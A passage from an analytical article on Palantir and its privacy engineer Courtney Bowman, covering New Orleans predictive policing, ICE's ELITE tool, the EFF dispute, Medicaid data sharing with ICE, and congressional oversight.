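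Karp, Palantir's chief executive, has been blunter and has gone further than anything Bowman has signed. In Fox Business' *Palantir CEO warns US against Europe's AI regulation path*, he urged the United States to avoid Europe's approach while the Trump administration considered how to regulate AI.

### Advice that favours the adviser

In both 2023 and 2025, Palantir advised the government to invest in the data infrastructure that AI depends on, which Palantir sells. Palantir's *AI ethics and governance* describes the company's AI platform as supporting eight themes of responsible AI. Palantir also responded to a Pentagon request for information on responsible-AI products and services (Palantir, 2023).

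The advice may still be right. An agency that does not know which data trained a model will struggle to explain the model's mistakes, and a company that has built such systems for 20 years should know what they need. But some of it is hard to justify on those grounds. Palantir listed confusion over who is responsible for what an AI system does among the national security risks it described to OSTP, and proposed investing in platforms and governance tools to remedy it. Software that records who approved a strike cannot settle whether that person, their commander or the supplier should answer for it.

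OSTP also asked how to keep the AI market competitive. Palantir replied that the government should often buy commercial products instead of building its own. Doing so protects suppliers from government competition but does nothing to stop one supplier from dominating the others.

Lawmakers could specify what a system must do, which would let them take the useful part of the advice without favouring Palantir. They could require an agency to trace its data, retrieve its logs and export both, but let it use Palantir's software, a rival's or its own.

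In the letter Bowman signed in 2026, Palantir called its legal responsibilities "the floor". It said it had built data protection controls well before the GDPR, and had begun building law-of-war principles into its defence software before any government required it to. If so, engineers can sometimes act sooner than lawmakers. But above the legal minimum, the company decides how much protection is enough, and it said that contracts and commercial confidentiality limit what it can disclose about its work.

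## How do Bowman and Palantir answer their civil liberties critics?

Critics ask what happens when a government agency uses Palantir's software for something they consider wrong. The company replies that customers control their own data and that it neither collects nor sells that data. It also says that access controls and audit logs make misuse more difficult and easier to trace, and that working with difficult institutions does more good than refusing to. Most of these replies are corporate statements, but Bowman also spoke for himself in the oldest of the disputes, over policing in New Orleans.

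### Predictive policing in New Orleans

In February 2012, Mayor Mitch Landrieu signed an agreement that gave New Orleans free use of Palantir's software. The Verge (2018) reported that the police used it for social network analysis, in which analysts started with shooting victims and traced their links to other people through police records. This produced a list of about 3,900 people whom the city considered most at risk of shooting somebody or being shot. The city called some of them to meetings, where officials offered job training and threatened prosecution if they offended again.

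Because the software was a gift, the agreement never went through public procurement. Neither the president of the city council nor the chair of its criminal justice committee had heard of it.

Bowman worked closely on the project. In a talk at Berkeley in May 2016, he said that such programmes "only work if the community is comfortable" with how the police use the information, and knows about it. New Orleans did not meet that standard. Palantir had mentioned the project in public, and Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had heard a conference talk about it. In *New Orleans Program Offers Lessons In Pitfalls Of Predictive Policing*, Stanley (2018) accepted that the programme was not secret, but pointed out that council members do not follow big-data conferences.

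After The Verge's report, Bowman contacted the ACLU to correct it. He said that social media posts had not been collected in bulk and that "opaque algorithms, statistical models, machine learning, or AI" had not been used. Stanley was glad to hear it, but replied that it made no difference to the argument about public debate. The correction would not have helped people on the list much either. Some were there because of cards that officers filled in after encounters with residents, including encounters that led to no arrest. The police chief had made the number of cards a measure of officers' performance. These cards seem a good example of what Bowman's book calls irresponsibly collected data.

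An email from the same month reflects better on Bowman. A police analyst had asked whether Palantir could help rank individuals by their risk of involvement in a shooting. Bowman objected that "an opaque scoring algorithm substitutes the veneer of quantitative certainty" for human judgment and responsibility. He also mentioned the bad publicity that a similar list had brought the Chicago police, so he was partly concerned about reputation. Still, the email shows Palantir's privacy staff resisting a customer's request.

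The police also had a "gang member scorecard", which they described as an ordinary spreadsheet, made without Palantir, that sorted names by number of gun-related events. They said nobody had used it. It is unclear whether they made it before or after Bowman's email, but a supplier's objection can do little to stop a customer who can make such a scorecard in a spreadsheet.

There is also no good evidence that the programme worked. Murders fell at first, but an evaluation of the wider anti-violence strategy found no statistically significant decline in the targeted neighbourhoods that matched its start date. The city let the agreement with Palantir lapse in 2018. The ACLU proposes a law requiring elected officials to approve surveillance technology before the police acquire it. Such a law takes that decision away from the police department, which software settings cannot do.

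### Separate databases, one search

The dispute over Palantir's federal work starts from the power an agency gains when it can search other agencies' records. Someone who enrols in Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, gives an address to get medical care. Immigration authorities have that person's immigration status and photograph, but the address they have may be years out of date. An officer with both sets of records knows whom to arrest and where to find them.

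Palantir's ELITE application does this for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump's Abusive Removal Campaign* (Feng and Stanley, 2026) describes it from a user guide that the news site 404 Media obtained. Officers see potential targets on a map, with each person's name, photograph, date of birth and a confidence score for their address. The data come from the health department, the citizenship service and, most likely, a commercial data broker. The score rates an address rather than a person, unlike the ranking Bowman rejected in New Orleans.

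In January 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argued that the danger comes when government pools records and uses them for unrelated purposes. Palantir published a rebuttal, and the two sides spoke on 2 February. On 6 March, Bowman signed the company's reply to further questions from EFF, and EFF then published its own response.

Palantir (2026) denied that it was building a "master database" across federal departments, or that anyone had asked it to. It had faced that accusation since June 2025, when Wyden and Ocasio-Cortez (2025) and eight other Democrats in Congress wrote to Karp about reports of a searchable database of tax records. EFF replied that it had objected to ICE being able to search many databases through one interface, and had never alleged a single database. For the officer, EFF said, whether the data sits in one database or many "can be a distinction without a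 difference".

EFF has the stronger argument here. The neighbouring county in the licence plate example could refuse a request for its data, but the health department and the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent, both answer to the president. If the president wants them to share data, separate databases give the people in the records little protection. The departments do still need sharing agreements, which a court can examine.

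In an older, undated statement, Palantir said that it provides no surveillance or data collection tools, is not a data broker, and works with information its customers already have. The critics cited here object to what an agency can do after combining its records, and none of them has shown that Palantir sells personal data. ICE can buy data from a broker and search it in Palantir's software even if Palantir sells no data itself.

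Palantir's better argument for linking records is that officers need to know whether a court has blocked someone's removal or whether the person has a status that rules it out. A linked record could prevent a wrongful arrest. ICE could support this argument by publishing how often such checks have prevented one.

### What ICE does with ELITE

In the letter Bowman signed, Palantir described ELITE as a tool for finding the likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final removal orders or serious criminal charges. The company denied that ELITE was meant to find places where many potential detainees live.

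EFF answered with sworn testimony from Oregon, where ICE agents said they used ELITE to decide where to carry out sweeps. Feng and Stanley add that agents said the app showed how many people in a location had an "immigration nexus", a category broad enough to include naturalised citizens. EFF also cited a leaked guide for "Special Operations" with instructions to turn off filters to display every target in a dataset.

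Both accounts could be honest, because Palantir was describing what the tool is for and the agents were describing what they did with it. But the agents' testimony is better evidence of how the tool was used than Palantir's description. The filters also matter for Bowman's general approach because they narrowed what an officer saw, much as selective revelation does. Officers were officially instructed to turn them off, so an audit log of a session with the filters off would show an officer following instructions.

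EFF also reported that nearly one in five ICE arrests were street arrests of Latino people with no criminal history or removal order. This is a serious charge against ICE, but it is weaker evidence about ELITE because it does not show how officers chose those people or streets.

EFF accepted Palantir's correction that it has no contract with Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that includes the Border Patrol, though Palantir added that it might work for CBP in future. The correction matters because critics have confused CBP with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). After a Border Patrol officer killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January, Bove (2026) reported in *Palantir/ICE connections draw fire as questions raised about tool tracking Medicaid data* that the outrage might reach Palantir.

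The company also denied building a database of protesters, or knowing of one. EFF cited an officer who had scanned the faces of protesters and observers and threatened to add them to a "nice little database". It asked how Palantir made sure that ICE did not use its tools against people who watch or record officers. Palantir did not explain, and its denial does not answer that question. Nothing in the exchange shows that Palantir's software held the officer's scans.

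Palantir wrote that data sharing between departments follows formal agreements and the Privacy Act. EFF objected that Palantir had named no legal basis for using Medicaid data in sweeps, and that legality is too low a standard for human rights. The first objection is only partly right, because in December 2025 a federal judge had allowed ICE to receive some Medicaid data on immigrants without lawful status. The second is harder to dismiss, since Palantir itself describes the law as a minimum standard.

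EFF had also asked what reports of misuse the company had received and what it had changed as a result. Palantir pointed to its audit logs and its internal review process, but gave no example of either leading to a change. EFF responded that authoritarian governments have often kept extensive records of their own abuses.

### When the customer sets the rules

Palantir openly says that its customers control the privacy safeguards in its software. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder, has written that those running the system "can change the policy as they see fit", while permanent audit trails let senior leaders "watch the watchers". Palantir said in its 2022 brochure that a customer's administrators can update the institution's policies and review the reasons that users give. A company white paper describes the privacy controls as ready "for customers to deploy".

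This arrangement suits an organisation whose leaders want to catch employees who break its rules, such as an investigator looking up her former husband. But suppose that ICE's leaders order officers to search for everyone in a neighbourhood who might be deportable. Those searches would be authorised, so the people who review the log, who work for the same leaders, would have nothing to report.

A judge or an inspector general could still use the log later to establish what the agency did, but only if someone outside the agency knows enough to ask for it and has the power to get it.

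OODA Loop's 2020 podcast interview with Bowman has the same gap. The site's summary, *Courtney Bowman, Privacy and Civil Liberties Engineer, Palantir Technologies*, concludes that privacy need not suffer even in a major crisis if an organisation has a secure data architecture and a strategy with the right objectives. In immigration enforcement, people disagree about the objectives, and a secure architecture cannot settle that disagreement.

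The Medicaid case has tested these arguments in court. The December ruling let health officials give ICE details such as home addresses, but only for immigrants without lawful status in the states that had sued. In January 2026, officials sent ICE a file on millions of people, including some in the country legally. ICE then gave Palantir data that the agency should not have had, according to NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026).

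ICE was supposed to delete the file. In July, the government admitted that health officials had accidentally sent it again. ICE deleted the new copy, then searched more widely and found that half a dozen users still had the January copy. An ICE section chief told the court it was technically difficult to promise that the agency had found every version.

Palantir told NPR that customers control their data and manage access to it, and that it had purged the dataset on the government's instructions. This may be accurate, but customer control offered little protection here because the customer was the agency that should not have had the file. The states asked how officials had made sure that contractors deleted the data. The government answered that ICE had shared it in a Microsoft Teams chat and had since deleted it from the chat. Palantir's audit log starts when data enters its platform, so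 it would not cover a file sent by chat. NPR did not report whether anyone had loaded the file into ELITE.

The transfer to Palantir became public because more than 20 Democratic attorneys general had sued and could demand documents. Customer-run controls had not exposed it. The judge had already paused the sharing in late May. But courts protect people unevenly. In September, the same judge was unsure how the order applied to people who came to the country as children and have temporary protection, so he told the two sides to agree on its scope, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*. A New York judge refused to block a separate plan to share aid recipients' information, ruling that the nonprofits challenging it had not shown irreparable harm, Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reported.

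### Engagement or refusal

The supplier might restrain the customer if the customer's own controls can't. Palantir argued in the March letter that protecting rights requires working with the institutions whose tasks are in tension with those rights, and that it should move towards the hardest problems. It said it regularly turns down work that conflicts with its values, but gave no examples.

Palantir talks to its critics. It reported more than 15 long discussions with outside groups in the first weeks of 2026. Amnesty International's *Palantir* (2025) records that when Amnesty wrote to Palantir and another surveillance supplier, Babel Street, in July 2025, only Palantir replied. But the argument for engagement depends on Palantir having influence over its customers, and to show that, it would need to point to something ICE did differently because Palantir objected. Bowman's email to the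 New Orleans police is better evidence than anything in the letter.

Engaging with an agency can also draw a supplier further into the agency's work. Palantir used to stress that within ICE it worked only with the investigations branch. Mijente, an immigrant rights group, answered that agents from this branch led workplace raids in which ICE detained thousands of people. The distinction matters much less now that Palantir acknowledges that ELITE helps locate people for removal. NPR (2025) reported that in May 2025 thirteen former employees, including one who had worked on Palantir's privacy and civil liberties team, condemned the company's work for the Trump administration.

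Feng and Stanley hold the administration ultimately responsible for the deportation campaign. They consider a supplier more culpable if it creates demand for its product, builds it specially for the customer, has few competitors able to do the same, or adapts it to abusive tactics. Palantir meets at least the second condition, since it has configured ICE's case management system for the agency's needs. ICE has also called Palantir the only company that can meet its requirements, but it was justifying a contract awarded without competition and so had an incentive to say this.

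The evidence on demand is mixed. *Palantir Is Profiting from Trump's Ravenous Appetite for Deportations*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes an internal message in which a senior executive wrote that Palantir had "prototyped a new set of data integrations and workflows with ICE" and that the new administration's priorities had accelerated the work. This suggests that Palantir helps design the system rather than only selling software, but the message does not show who proposed what.

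A refusal by Palantir would therefore probably hurt ICE more than Anthropic's refusal hurt the Pentagon. Palantir could reasonably answer that ICE would turn to a replacement with weaker logs and looser permissions. That is a serious argument for staying, but it would justify staying whatever ICE did. For its engagement to restrain ICE, Palantir would have to say what would make it leave.

### What outsiders can check

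Outsiders can read contracts, court testimony and some government privacy assessments, but they can't see which filters ICE officers have switched off, how often a supervisor has questioned a search, or how ICE selects its targets. ICE and Palantir would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) whether the agency had used ImmigrationOS, a $30 million extension of its case system, to help compile its "Worst of the Worst" lists.

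Palantir justifies its reticence by citing the protection for commercial confidentiality in the UN principles on business and human rights. Under the same principles, companies should also disclose enough for others to judge how they have responded to a particular harm. An independent assessor bound by confidentiality could meet both demands. In February 2026, New York City's comptroller asked Palantir's directors to commission such an assessment of the company's Homeland Security work (*Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment*, 2026).

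On 26 March, Bowman spoke at Harvard about AI surveillance with Timothy Edgar, a privacy and civil liberties lawyer who teaches there. The Berkman Klein Center listed the event as in-person and unrecorded, so it added nothing to the public record of Bowman's views.

Congress has so far relied mainly on letters. In December 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jamie Raskin asked two inspectors general to investigate no-bid contracts with companies including Palantir, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir, GEO Targeted by Democrats in Call for DoD, DHS Probe* (2025). In April 2026, lawmakers sent Homeland Security and ICE 11 requests, including one to identify every database and program used in immigration enforcement and its developer, Biometric Update reported. More than two dozen House Democrats wrote to Palantir and 11 other suppliers in November. By then, Homeland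 Security had signed a five-year, $1 billion purchasing agreement with Palantir, according to Talking Points Memo's *A Group of House Dems Demand Answers From Tech Companies*.

Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and with it the power to issue subpoenas. Terpstra (2026), in *Can Democrats deliver on a promise to rein in ICE?*, calls subpoena power their strongest tool, though ICE's funding and the White House limit its reach. Palantir is preparing for the change. Jon Tester, a former Democratic senator, has an advisory agreement with the company, according to EconoTimes' *Jon Tester Says He Has Palantir Advisory Deal* (2026). The most useful records for Congress to demand would be ELITE's list of data sources, ICE's instructions to users, the audit logs from a few large operations, and any reports of misuse Palantir has received.
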